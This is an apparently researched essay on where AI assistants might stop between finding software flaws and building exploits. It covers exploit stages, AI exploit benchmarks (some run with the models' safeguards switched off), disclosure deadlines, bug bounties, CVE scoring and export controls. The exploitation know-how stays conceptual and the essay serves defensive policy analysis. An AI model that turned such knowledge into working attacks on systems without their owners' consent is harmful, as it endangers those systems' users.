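# Where AI assistants draw the line between finding software flaws and building exploits

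## The steps from a software flaw to a working attack

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program or device that lets someone break a security rule the system should enforce, such as the rule that a web page may not read files on a visitor's computer. Nearly every large program has some. Security researchers look for them so that the maker can issue a repair, called a patch, while criminals and spies use them to break into systems. Until recently, finding them took people with rare skills and a lot of time, but AI models now do much of this work. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that one model built five working attack chains in laboratory tests. Patches now exist for the flaws that Anthropic reported.

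Work of this kind is dual use (it serves both defence and attack), so a company that offers an AI assistant has to decide how much of it the assistant will do, and for whom. An obvious place to stop is where a flaw turns into an attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on 898 cases built from real flaws, puts that point at exploitation, which means turning a vulnerability, "which is not yet an attack", into a concrete effect such as opening files without permission. But several steps lie between the flaw and the effect, and their size varies a great deal from one flaw to the next.

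### Five steps

The first step is to find a flaw, whether by reading the code, feeding the program random input, or having a model search for one. *Vulnerability*, a page by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of flaws, defines a vulnerability as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a security policy, written or unwritten. A bad configuration can qualify as well as a coding error. At the end of this step, the finder knows where the code seems wrong and why. That is often enough to fix it, but it doesn't establish whether an outsider can reach the faulty code. A maintainer with hundreds of such reports will want to know which ones are real.

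A proof of concept is an input or a small program that shows a flaw is real and reachable, often only by making the target crash. It need not give anyone any control over the target. A maintainer can run it against the old version to confirm the report and against the new version to check the fix. The term's meaning varies, however. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues exploits for defenders, uses it for an immature exploit, one that may not work against most targets, and ranks it below a weaponized exploit.

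The third step produces an exploit primitive, a reliable partial power such as reading a piece of memory that should be out of reach. *PrimSynth* (2026), a paper on flaws in Linux, follows Google's Project Zero team in defining a primitive as a "capability granted during an exploit that is reasonably generic." It is generic because quite different bugs, each particular to one program, may yield the same primitive. An attacker can combine several primitives into a stronger one. Defenders can also use primitives to judge new bugs, as the security researcher Ben Hawkes proposes in Isosceles' *Exploit Equivalence Classes*. If somebody has already exploited a bug that gave the same primitive, on the same platform and against the same defences, the new bug is exploitable too, and nobody needs to write another exploit to prove it.

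A working exploit gives its holder unauthorized power over the target, such as the ability to run code of their choosing. Wang and colleagues write that defenders want exploits because they show how severe a flaw is, help decide which patches go first, and test whether a protective measure holds. A successful exploit proves that a flaw can be exploited, but as Hawkes points out, a failed attempt proves little, because someone else may succeed. He thinks defenders write far too few exploits, and so they label many bugs "high risk" whose exploitability is very uncertain while giving too little attention to others already known to be dangerous. If he is right, an assistant that refuses every request for an exploit makes work harder for the defenders who decide which flaws to patch first.

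Weaponization makes the exploit usable in a real attack. An exploit that works on a laboratory machine may fail half the time, take a minute to run, or leave a trail of crash reports. According to the Chrome security team at Google (2024), attackers prefer flaws that trigger every time, within seconds, on many platforms, without any action by the user and without leaving a trace. Attackers also want flaws that stay usable for a long time, because analysing a flaw and building it into a set of tools takes a lot of work up front, and some attackers sell exploits by subscription. Defenders have little use for most of this, since they can decide which flaws to patch first without an exploit that avoids detection. The exception is a red team, a group that an organisation engages to attack it as a real intruder would.

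Harm can begin before weaponization. Google notes that an unsophisticated attacker can spread an unreliable attack widely and needs to succeed only a small fraction of the time.

### What makes the later steps hard

Much of the difficulty of turning a crash into control of a program comes from defenses that engineers have added. Memory randomization places a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know which addresses to target. A sandbox confines the risky part of a program, such as the part of a browser that runs code from web pages, and gives it few permissions. An attacker who takes over that part needs another flaw to escape. Hawkes describes the effect of a sandbox in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Two well-known primitives used to be sufficient proof that a V8 bug was fully exploitable. Once V8 has its own sandbox,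 those primitives give an attacker power only inside it, and escaping requires another step.

Wang and colleagues found that switching on the standard defences substantially reduced AI agents' success, but some exploits still worked. Google argues that partial measures are still worth having because many attackers have limited skill, and stopping only those attackers still protects some people. Field data fit this argument reasonably well. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a yearly review by Google's threat analysts, reports that several attacks on mobile phones in 2025 had to chain three or more flaws together, and that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the previously unpatched flaws that attackers used. The analysts interpret the browser figure as a sign that hardening works, but they acknowledge that attackers may also have become better at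 hiding.

Defences that work by making attackers do more work are less useful when that work becomes cheap. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes an automated system that reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and produced 948 working exploits for $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per exploit. All of the exploits let someone who already has a limited account on a machine take full control of it, so an attacker would still need a way onto the machine.

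### Zero-days, N-days and the patch gap

The value of an exploit also depends on who knows about the flaw. In the simplest sense, a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, but definitions vary. Google Project Zero uses the term for a flaw that attackers know about and the vendor has no patch for. Charrier and colleagues count a flaw only if somebody maliciously used it before a patch was public. By that definition, they counted 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. An N-day is a flaw that is already public but not yet patched everywhere.

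N-days exist because fixes take time to reach the systems that need them. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the systems at risk. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, adds that part of this gap often comes before users can get the fix. For example, a chip maker may have a fix ready, but phone owners have nothing to install until phone makers build it into their own updates. Some systems can stay vulnerable for a long time. Almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, 3% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable.

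During the gap, the fix itself shows where the flaw was. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can use this information. The researchers gave agents the old and repaired versions of programs in compiled form, without source code or any description of the flaw. The test covered 100 real flaws, mostly errors in how a program handles memory, and the companies had switched off their models' safeguards for it. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, produced a valid proof of concept for 88 flaws and a working exploit for 20. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 produced a valid proof of concept for 85 and a working exploit for 6. On a subset of 20 flaws, Codex exploited five when it had the repaired version to compare and two when it did not. With so few flaws, the size of the effect is uncertain. Two of Codex's 20 exploits still worked when the researchers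 turned on standard hardening.

Google reported an AI framework outside the laboratory that turned patches into exploits with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Finding a flaw from its patch takes almost no work, since the patch points to it. An assistant that declined only to hunt for unknown flaws could still be used to build exploits this way.

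### The distance depends on the flaw

The steps are furthest apart for memory errors in browser engines. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave nine models 41 known V8 flaws and their patches, left all of Chrome's usual protections for the engine on, and graded progress in finer steps than the five above. Of the eight models open to the public in spring 2026, the best at causing failures did so on as many as 27 flaws in the main test. None of the eight ran its own code in that test, and only one did so in any variant, on a single flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41. Its results also varied much less with the kind of flaw than the other models' did, so the gap between a crash and a working attack depends partly on the attacker.

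Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, is the opposite case. Log4j is a free component that keeps a record of what a program does, and developers had built it into thousands of other software packages. The flaw let anyone who could get a suitable message into that record run code on the machine. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to study major incidents, describes what happened in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after Log4j, and enclosed a proof of concept. This was coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. Apache's volunteers worked on the fix in public view and added it to the source code on 5 December. On 9 December a Chinese security company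 posted about the flaw, possibly after studying the unreleased fix, though the Board could not confirm this. Apache released the upgrade the next day.

Attackers had already started by then. One company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after publication, and five days later the network company Cloudflare was counting 400 attempts a second. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0 because exploiting it took little skill and required no account on the system or action by a user. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, called exploiting it "unbelievably simple". Turning the proof of concept into a working exploit took almost no further work. Even so, the Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, though it warned that no authoritative count exists and that researchers' scans were hard to tell from attacks.

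Log4Shell was an extreme case, but similar ones have followed. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* records attempts to exploit another flaw of maximum severity within hours of its disclosure on 3 December 2025. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes a case from August 2026. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a patch for discussion, and a website began to receive probes for the flaw within about ten minutes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a passage in which Madhavapeddy says he then found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. An attacker with a capable agent may need only a hint to exploit flaws like these.

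Flaws that are easy to exploit are also not rare. Charrier and colleagues attribute roughly 35% of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025 to memory errors. Much of the rest were flaws in which a program acts on input it should have rejected, or fails to check who is making a request. Several of those types give an attacker reliable control without the complexity of a memory exploit. ExploitGym, CyberBinGym and ExploitBench all draw mainly on memory errors and browser-engine bugs, so the wide gap they show between causing a crash and gaining control applies to the harder-to-exploit portion of the flaws attackers use.

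An assistant that will find and prove a flaw but won't write the exploit therefore withholds most of the work of attacking a V8 memory error, but almost none of the work of attacking something like Log4Shell. Refusing to write proofs of concept too would fix this, but maintainers would lose the input they use to confirm a report and check a repair.

An assistant could stop at a particular step, or it could decide on other grounds. One is who is asking. A developer can set up access tiers, which are levels of permitted use granted after checking who the user is and what the work is. Another is the target, since an exploit aimed at one's own test machine differs from the same exploit aimed at a stranger's server. Both are hard to judge from the text of a request, which is often the only information a safety classifier (a separate AI system that watches requests and answers and blocks those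 it judges dangerous) has. A third is attacker uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the best other tools available. For Log4Shell, the uplift may have been very small once people were trading variants of the exploit on Twitter.

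## What disclosure practice, bug bounties and CVE records ask of a finder

People who look for software flaws had to decide how far to go long before AI models could do the work, and the organisations that deal with them have written down many of the answers. Coordination centres and standards bodies describe what a report should contain and when its details may become public. Companies that invite outside testers list which systems they may test and what they may do there. These rules mostly restrict where a finder may run an exploit and when other people may see it, and hardly any forbid writing one.

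### What goes into a report

CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* lists the exact versions of the affected product, how the finder discovered the flaw, proof-of-concept code or instructions for reproducing the problem, the impact and, ideally, a suggested fix. CERT/CC warns that a report without enough information may be delayed or rejected. Clear instructions can replace code, and the list does not include an exploit that gives control of the target.

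CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* is a set of model rules for organisations to copy and adapt. The rules range in strength from "must" to "may", and including a proof-of-concept exploit is a "may", so finders can leave it out. They should not send a raw crash dump (the record a program leaves when it fails) or the output of a tool that feeds a program random input, unless they explain why it amounts to a vulnerability. Another rule bars finders from sending large numbers of low-quality reports, which matters more now that AI-written reports are flooding maintainers.

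Google's Project Zero sets itself a higher standard. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team reports only substantially severe flaws whose security impact it has demonstrated, and that it wants its reports to be reproducible and to show that an attacker can reach the flaw. She accepts that vendors may treat weaker reports differently. This standard seems fair, because a finder who plans to publish on a fixed date, whatever the vendor says, ought to have shown that the problem is real.

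The international standards place much lighter demands on finders because they address the vendor, whoever makes or maintains the product. ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), or ISO/IEC 29147, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish information about fixes. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and now lists it for revision. The European edition, ISO's *Information technology* (2020), has the same text. The shared text includes an annex on what information vendors should request in a report, and it makes a disclosure timeline an optional part of a vendor's policy. The vendor checks whether a reported flaw is real as a stage of its own process.

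A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors handle reports internally. ISO is revising this one too, and the working draft, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, is for anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities. The planned replacement for ISO/IEC 29147, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*, is for anyone who practises disclosure to reduce the risk to users. If the final version keeps that wording, it will apply to finders as well as vendors, including AI companies that report flaws their own models have found.

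### The dispute over publishing exploits

Sending an exploit privately to the people who can fix the flaw has never been very controversial, but publishing one has been. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) told Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, that it would start disclosing every reported vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. Some readers wondered whether it had adopted "full disclosure", the practice of publishing everything known about a flaw, including exploit code. CERT/CC replied, "We will not distribute exploits." In its experience, making exploits available helped few people compared with the number harmed by their malicious use. A column in Route Fifty (2000) called the policy a well-crafted effort to find a middle position between two camps.

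Elias Levy, chief technology officer of SecurityFocus, instead defended publishing exploit code, which his company's mailing list sometimes carried. He told ZDNet in *CERT to disclose software flaws* that full disclosure had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one in ten years, though exploits remained its most contentious part. He thought exploits were often necessary because in many cases nothing else explained a problem as well. Many system administrators also felt they could protect themselves better if they knew more about the threat.

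Full disclosure also put pressure on vendors. Even CERT/CC, which wanted to keep exploits out of circulation, accepted that finders who saw no responsible way to get a flaw published would release it themselves to force the vendor to act. The best evidence comes from Project Zero's FAQ (2019, last updated July 2025). The team says its researchers spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. After the team imposed a 90-day deadline, vendors fixed about 95.5% of its reported flaws in time, leaving 95 that became public without a patch. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

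These figures have no comparison group, and vendors may have been getting faster anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from other finders' bugs waiting longer. Still, vendors went from taking six months or never fixing a bug to nearly always fixing it within the deadline, and it seems unlikely that this prioritizing explains all of such a large change. The figures support deadlines, but they are little help in deciding whether the finder should publish an exploit when the deadline arrives.

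Project Zero argues that its proof-of-concept code rarely helps attackers because it usually covers only one flaw in a chain of several, and an attacker must do substantial work to find the rest and make the chain reliable. Anyone capable of that work could probably have found another flaw. Defenders can use the code to test a fix, detect some attacks and decide which patches to install first. Project Zero makes an exception for "full chain" exploits, which contain every step of an attack, and it notes that opportunistic attackers prefer flaws that need little further work, such as errors in a program's logic. Its argument is therefore much weaker for a flaw like Log4Shell than for a memory error in a browser.

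AI models weaken this argument, because they can do much of the work that Project Zero assumed would take attackers a lot of effort. But they also weaken the case for withholding proofs of concept. With its safeguards off, the best agent in CyberBinGym could usually produce a proof of concept from the old and repaired programs. Once a patch is out, then, withholding one gives little protection against an attacker who has such an agent, though it still gives some against attackers with weaker tools. The same agent built a working exploit for only a fifth of the flaws, so publishing an exploit would often give the agent's user something the agent could not produce.

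CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* no longer includes its promise not to distribute exploits, and CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* says the decision to publish proof-of-concept code should be made case by case. The guide recommends releasing at least enough information for people to act on, because administrators often put off patching until they have a good reason. It also allows some reports to be held back indefinitely when exploitation could endanger lives, as long as there is no sign that attackers know about the flaw. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites earlier Carnegie Mellon University research which found that neither immediate full disclosure nor permanent secrecy was best for society.

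### When the details may become public

Most of the argument since then has been about timing. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range and recommends treating any deadline as the start of a negotiation. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attacks have begun, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. Project Zero has negotiated much less. By July 2025 it had extended its deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, hardware flaws for which it allowed 216 days.

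In 2021 Project Zero began to hold back technical details for 30 days after a patch if the vendor fixed the flaw before the deadline, so that users had time to install the fix (Willis, 2021). In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the vendor patches a flaw on day 47 and the details come out on day 77. On 13 November 2026 Silvanovich announced that the team was dropping the 30-day delay and would shorten the deadline in stages. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's 90-day window for the flaws it reports to others.

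| Policy | Deadline, counted from the report | If a fix comes first |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, since October 2000 | 45 days | No change |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | Details 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero's new rule, from Silvanovich | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | No change |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Full technical details 30 days after the patch |

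Project Zero's new rule at first gives vendors more time before a flaw's details are published if they patch it in under 60 days, and less if they take longer than that. If a vendor patches on day 47, the details used to be published on day 77 and are now published on day 90, unless the vendor requests earlier publication. When the deadline falls to 60 days, the threshold will drop to 30 days. When the deadline falls to 30 days, every vendor will have less time than under the old rule.

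Silvanovich and Anthropic give similar reasons for hurrying. They say AI models have made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it, so keeping a report secret protects users for a shorter time. Anthropic says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries but gives no rate. But CERT/CC still considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. Vendors warned Project Zero that an overly strict deadline could make them fix a minor Project Zero bug before a more serious one reported by someone else, and that vendors who could not meet it might stop trying. Project Zero adopted the gradual schedule partly for these reasons.

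The two new policies differ on whether secrecy after a patch is still useful. Silvanovich thinks it is not, because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. She calls zero time from patch to exploit a "reasonable, though imperfect, model" of how attackers behave, and she thinks a waiting period can put users at risk by making them think the details are still secret. Anthropic still has a waiting period but has shortened it from 45 days to 30. The CyberBinGym results support Silvanovich's view when it comes to finding a flaw and proving it exists. But agents often failed to turn a proof of concept into an exploit for the harder memory errors, so Anthropic's 30 days may still protect some users from those, provided that the withheld details include how to exploit the flaw.

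Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for more dangerous flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect the deadline because it has no bearing on whether attackers will discover a flaw. The premise is true, but the expected harm depends on the damage as well as the chance of discovery, and a vendor with few engineers has to choose which flaws to fix first. Project Zero can ignore severity more easily than most finders because it reports only serious flaws.

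Since July 2025, Project Zero has also experimented with announcing reports much earlier. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the affected product and the date the report's deadline expires. Willis wanted companies that build the affected product into their own to be ready for the fix. Technical details and proof-of-concept code stay private until the deadline. A typical entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's "Image Frameworks", reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), published on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the change.

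Willis expected that such a notice would not help attackers. That was a safe assumption when an expert needed weeks to search a large product for a flaw. The OCaml maintainer's agents worked out an exploit from a rough idea of the bug, which suggests that finders can safely release less and less detail before a fix. His case does not show that these notices are dangerous, because his agents had more information than a product name. But a notice that named a small component would reveal more than one that named "Image Frameworks".

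### Testing on someone else's system

A researcher can break a downloaded program at home without affecting anyone else, but finding a flaw in a website or online service often requires testing a machine that belongs to someone else and that other people are using. The owner can give permission through a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out the systems open to testing (the scope) and the conduct expected. A bug bounty adds payment for reports that meet set criteria. Following the policy does not settle whether the law protects the tester.

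CERT/CC's model rules for vulnerability testing require testers to stop once they have established that a vulnerability exists, or as soon as they come across sensitive data such as account numbers. Testers must not exploit the flaw more than is needed to prove it exists, copy data out, interrupt a service, or use one compromised system to reach another. They should not open a command line on the target or arrange to keep their access, and they should use only accounts they own or have permission to use.

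Bounty programmes commonly impose the same duty to stop once a tester has shown the impact. In the five steps, this means work ends somewhere between a proof of concept and a working exploit, depending on the flaw. Showing that one customer can open another's invoice may require opening one, which breaks a security rule and so amounts to a small working exploit. A tester with two test accounts can do this without seeing a stranger's data. The rules therefore allow a little exploitation where there is no other proof, and they limit whose data the tester may access.

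An AI assistant that adopted this rule would have to know where the code would run. The same request for an exploit could come from someone with a copy of the program on a laptop, a tester with permission to use a live site, or someone with no permission. A user could at least show a published scope, and a developer could check it, but that would not prove that the user will stay within it.

### Programmes that pay for working exploits

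Some organisations pay testers to go beyond finding a flaw and build a working exploit. Lee and Brumley note that Google's v8CTF programme rewards working exploits of any of the 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench. It offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits an exploit that runs code of their choosing on the deployed version of V8. Flaws that are already public qualify. CTF stands for "capture the flag", and the exploit has to retrieve a secret from a machine Google has set up for this.

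When the flaw is an N-day, Google pays the whole $10,000 for turning a known flaw into a working exploit, a step that ordinary bounty rules exclude. The exploit shows Google whether V8's defences hold and, if they do not, how somebody got round them. The price is also a rough guide to the human effort involved. The automated system described earlier produced Linux exploits for under $1,300 each, but the two figures are hard to compare because V8 is a different target with its own sandbox.

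Google opened a similar programme for the Linux kernel, kernelCTF, in 2023. Participants attack machines that Google provides, and later publish their exploits with an explanation of how they work. At Pwn2Own, a contest that began in 2007, researchers attack up-to-date products in front of judges, using flaws unknown to the makers. A contestant whose program only crashes the target does not win. The organisers then pass details of the flaws to the makers for repair.

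The model rules for live systems discourage a tester from taking control of the target, while v8CTF pays only testers who do. Both rules make sense, because in v8CTF the target's owner wants an exploit and the machine holds no customer data. How far a tester may go therefore depends on the target and the owner's consent. An assistant that refused to write any exploit could help with most ordinary bounty work but would be of little use for v8CTF, even though Google invites that work and learns from it.

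### What CVE records say about exploits

Defenders need a common name for a flaw once it becomes public, so CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each one a number. Authorised organisations, often the vendors themselves, assign numbers to flaws in their own areas, and a finder or vendor can request one. CERT/CC explains that the numbers feed public databases, which feed the scanning tools administrators use to find what to patch. If a vendor fixes a flaw without getting a number, administrators may miss the fix.

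A published CVE record must describe the flaw, list the affected products and link to at least one public reference. Information about exploits is optional. The organisation assigning the number can request evidence if it doubts a report, but the published record need not contain a proof of concept. This fits the record's purpose of alerting people to flaws they need to fix.

Administrators consider whether an exploit exists when they decide what to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the industry body FIRST maintains, rates severity from 0 to 10. Version 4.0, from 2023, includes a measure of exploit maturity with three main values. An analyst picks "Unreported" if there is no known public proof of concept or reported attack, and "Proof-of-Concept" if exploit code is public but there are no reported attacks and no known tools that make attacks easy. "Attacked"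 applies if attempted or successful attacks have been reported, or if such tools are available. Leaving the measure blank gives the same score as "Attacked", so missing information does not lower the score.

These categories do not match the five steps well. The previous version of CVSS had separate values for a proof of concept and for "functional" exploit code, meaning code that works in most situations. Version 4.0 has no "functional" value, so a public exploit that takes control of its target, but that nobody has packaged or used, can fall under "Proof-of-Concept" along with a file that merely crashes a program. This may matter little to administrators, who should patch in either case. But an AI developer deciding what its assistant may write would need to tell the two apart, and could not do so from a CVSS score.

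Another method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), replaces the single score with a series of questions that lead to a decision such as "patch now" or "wait for the next scheduled update". CERT/CC developed it, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has its own version. The question about exploitation has three possible answers: none, public proof of concept, and active. "Active" requires reliable evidence that real attackers are using an exploit, whereas in CVSS an easy-to-use tool is enough. "Public proof of concept" applies when code is available or when the way to exploit the flaw is already well known. For some flaws, a public description of the method therefore counts the same as public code, and an assistant's refusal to write that code would not change the flaw's category.

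Both systems distinguish between the existence of exploit code and its use by attackers. This helps measure risk, because many flaws with a public proof of concept may never be used in a known attack. But the labels describe what has already happened, so nobody can assign "Attacked" or "active" based on what one person intends to do with an exploit.

### Where exploit code may live

In March 2021, attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world through a group of newly patched flaws. Nguyen Jang, a Vietnamese security researcher, posted proof-of-concept code for the attack on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and GitHub removed it within hours. Some researchers accused GitHub of protecting a product of its owner, Microsoft, and pointed out that exploits for other companies' software stayed up. GitHub replied that attackers were actively exploiting the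 flaw and that the code broke its rules at the time.

The case for removing the exploit code was reasonable. The patches were only days old and many servers did not have them, so even code that needed some repair could have let more attackers in. But the patches were already public, skilled attackers had been using the flaws before the code appeared, and defenders wanted to study it. A site that removes exploits only when its parent company's customers are at risk also gives researchers good reason to post elsewhere.

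In June 2021, after asking for comments in April, GitHub adopted new rules that explicitly allow dual-use security tools and research on vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. The rules forbid using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as by hosting malicious code that an attack downloads. GitHub may also restrict an exploit during a widespread attack that relies on the copy on GitHub. It prefers to require visitors to log in, and removes the exploit only as a last resort. Owners can appeal.

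GitHub's rule therefore depends on whether an attack is using its service. A working exploit can stay up as long as it is there for research, and code that is less harmful on its own can come down if an attack is using it. GitHub can apply this rule because it can see what people download and where an attack gets its files. An AI developer sees what a user asks for and what the model writes, but it often cannot see what happens to the code afterwards.

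### One invented report

Suppose a researcher finds a memory error in a free library that many websites use to resize photographs. She makes an image file that crashes the library on her own computer. Two weeks later she has an exploit that uses the same error to run code. None of the rules above forbids her from creating the file or the exploit. On 1 March 2027 she reports the flaw to the library's maintainers and rates it high severity.

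Her image file and a short explanation satisfy CERT/CC's guidelines. The crash record alone would not, and the exploit is optional. She cannot enter the exploit in v8CTF, because the library is not part of V8. To meet Project Zero's standard, she would also have to show that an attacker could get such a file to the library.

One of the affected websites has a bounty programme with CERT/CC's model rules, and its upload page is in scope. Uploading the crashing image could take the site down for its users, which the rules forbid, even if it seems safer than the exploit. She should not use the exploit either, because it could open a command line on the server. She can send the site's operators the evidence from her own computer and ask how they want to proceed.

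The maintainers release a fix on 20 March. If she follows CERT/CC's timetable, she publishes on 15 April. The full technical details can come out on 19 April under Anthropic's timetable and on 30 April under Project Zero's. Without a fix, Anthropic's deadline would have been 31 March, and the other two dates would not have changed. The flaw gets a CVE number, and its record names the affected versions and links to the maintainers' notice but does not include her image file.

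At first, the flaw is rated "Unreported" in CVSS and "none" for exploitation in SSVC. When she posts the image file on GitHub, both ratings change to proof of concept. Adding the exploit would change neither, unless an analyst judged it easy enough to use to count as an attack tool, which would move the CVSS rating to "Attacked". GitHub lets her post both the file and the exploit. In May, criminals start breaking into websites with a program that downloads her exploit directly from her GitHub page. The SSVC rating becomes "active", and GitHub may put her page behind a login or take it down.

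## Export controls and criminal law on exploits and hacking tools

Under disclosure practice, researchers are largely free to write exploits on their own computers. They are more likely to face legal trouble when they pass an exploit, or a tool for using it, to someone else. Export controls restrict what may leave a country and who may receive it. For hacking, they apply mainly to tools that make or deliver exploits, but in June 2026 the US government extended them to two entire AI models. Criminal liability depends more on what a person intends and whether the target's owner agreed.

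### What the export lists cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries about exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Its members agree on lists of goods, which each member writes into its own law. In 2013 they defined a new category, "intrusion software", as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also take or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside.

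The definition gives memory randomization and sandboxing as examples of protective countermeasures, so it fits a working exploit for a browser memory error well. It fits an exploit for a flaw like Log4Shell less well, because that exploit can run an attacker's code without defeating such defences.

Entry 4.A.5 covers systems and equipment specially designed to work with intrusion software, and 4.D.4 covers software for the same purpose, but the members did not list intrusion software itself. The US notice in the Federal Register (2015) gives the original scope of these two entries as "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with, intrusion software". Entry 4.E.1 covers "technology", which in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Here it includes information for developing intrusion software.

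Some of the experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb sales of commercial spyware like FinFisher, which its maker marketed to secret police agencies, and not the exploits that security researchers use. A buyer of FinFisher gets the means to install it secretly on a target's machine, so the trade they had in mind is mostly in weaponized attacks. But 4.E.1 applies at an earlier step, because it covers information about how to develop the exploit. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) points out that the new category implicitly involved vulnerabilities and exploits, which export controls had not regulated before.

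### The 2015 objections and the 2017 exemptions

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed writing the entries into US law. Security researchers objected strongly. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the wording was too broad and vague and would damage American defence companies and researchers. He thought the answers BIS had published to common questions fixed neither problem.

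A good vulnerability report often explains how an exploit works. Under the 2013 language, that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and the finder would need a licence to send it to a vendor abroad. Katie Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that later renegotiated the text, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the language inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and threatened catastrophic delays for defenders.

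The US government dropped the proposal and went back to the other members in 2016 and 2017. Its official account, on govinfo, describes three significant changes that the members published in December 2017. They narrowed the hardware and software entries to tools for "command and control", generation and delivery. They exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. They also excluded certain products that provide software updates, because an updater can look like a tool for delivering code to someone's machine. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, read the result as good news for people who report flaws or dismantle networks of hijacked computers.

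BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain that the disclosure exemption applies only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix, and the information is exchanged for that purpose. System administrators, software developers and bug bounty organisers can all qualify as recipients. Sharing information with a foreign colleague out of general interest is not exempt, although research intended for publication may fall outside the controls for another reason. Anything already public is not controlled.

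Under these controls, a researcher may publish a detailed explanation of an exploit without a licence, but may need one to send the same explanation, if unpublished, to a single foreigner who has no role in fixing the flaw. This makes some sense, because licensing information that everyone can read would achieve little, but it also means the controls are weakest where the most attackers can benefit.

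### The US rule and its licence exception

The US version took effect in March 2022. BIS says the rule does not control exploits, even unpublished ones that are ready to run. A program that is both an exploit and a tool for delivering other exploits also counts as intrusion software, and the new entries do not cover it. Separate rules on arms exports may cover military exploits.

For example, an exploit that "jailbreaks" a phone, removing the manufacturer's restrictions, needs no licence under the rule. A commercial tool specially designed to deliver such exploits may need one if someone exports it, unless the tool is publicly available. A phone owner who downloads and uses the tool within the United States is not exporting it.

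Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, a law firm's summary, says exporters of items the rule covers need a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies. The main exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), permits most exports to private companies and friendly governments. The table gives BIS's general rules for a controlled hacking tool, leaving out some special cases.

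| Recipient | Location | Does ACE permit the export? |
|---|---|---|
| Private company or person | Most countries | Yes |
| Private company or person | Countries such as China and Russia | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is a US subsidiary, a financial or insurance company, or a civil medical institution |
| Government body | Most countries | Yes |
| Government body | Countries such as China and Russia | Generally no, even for disclosure |
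| Anyone | Embargoed countries such as Cuba and Iran | No |

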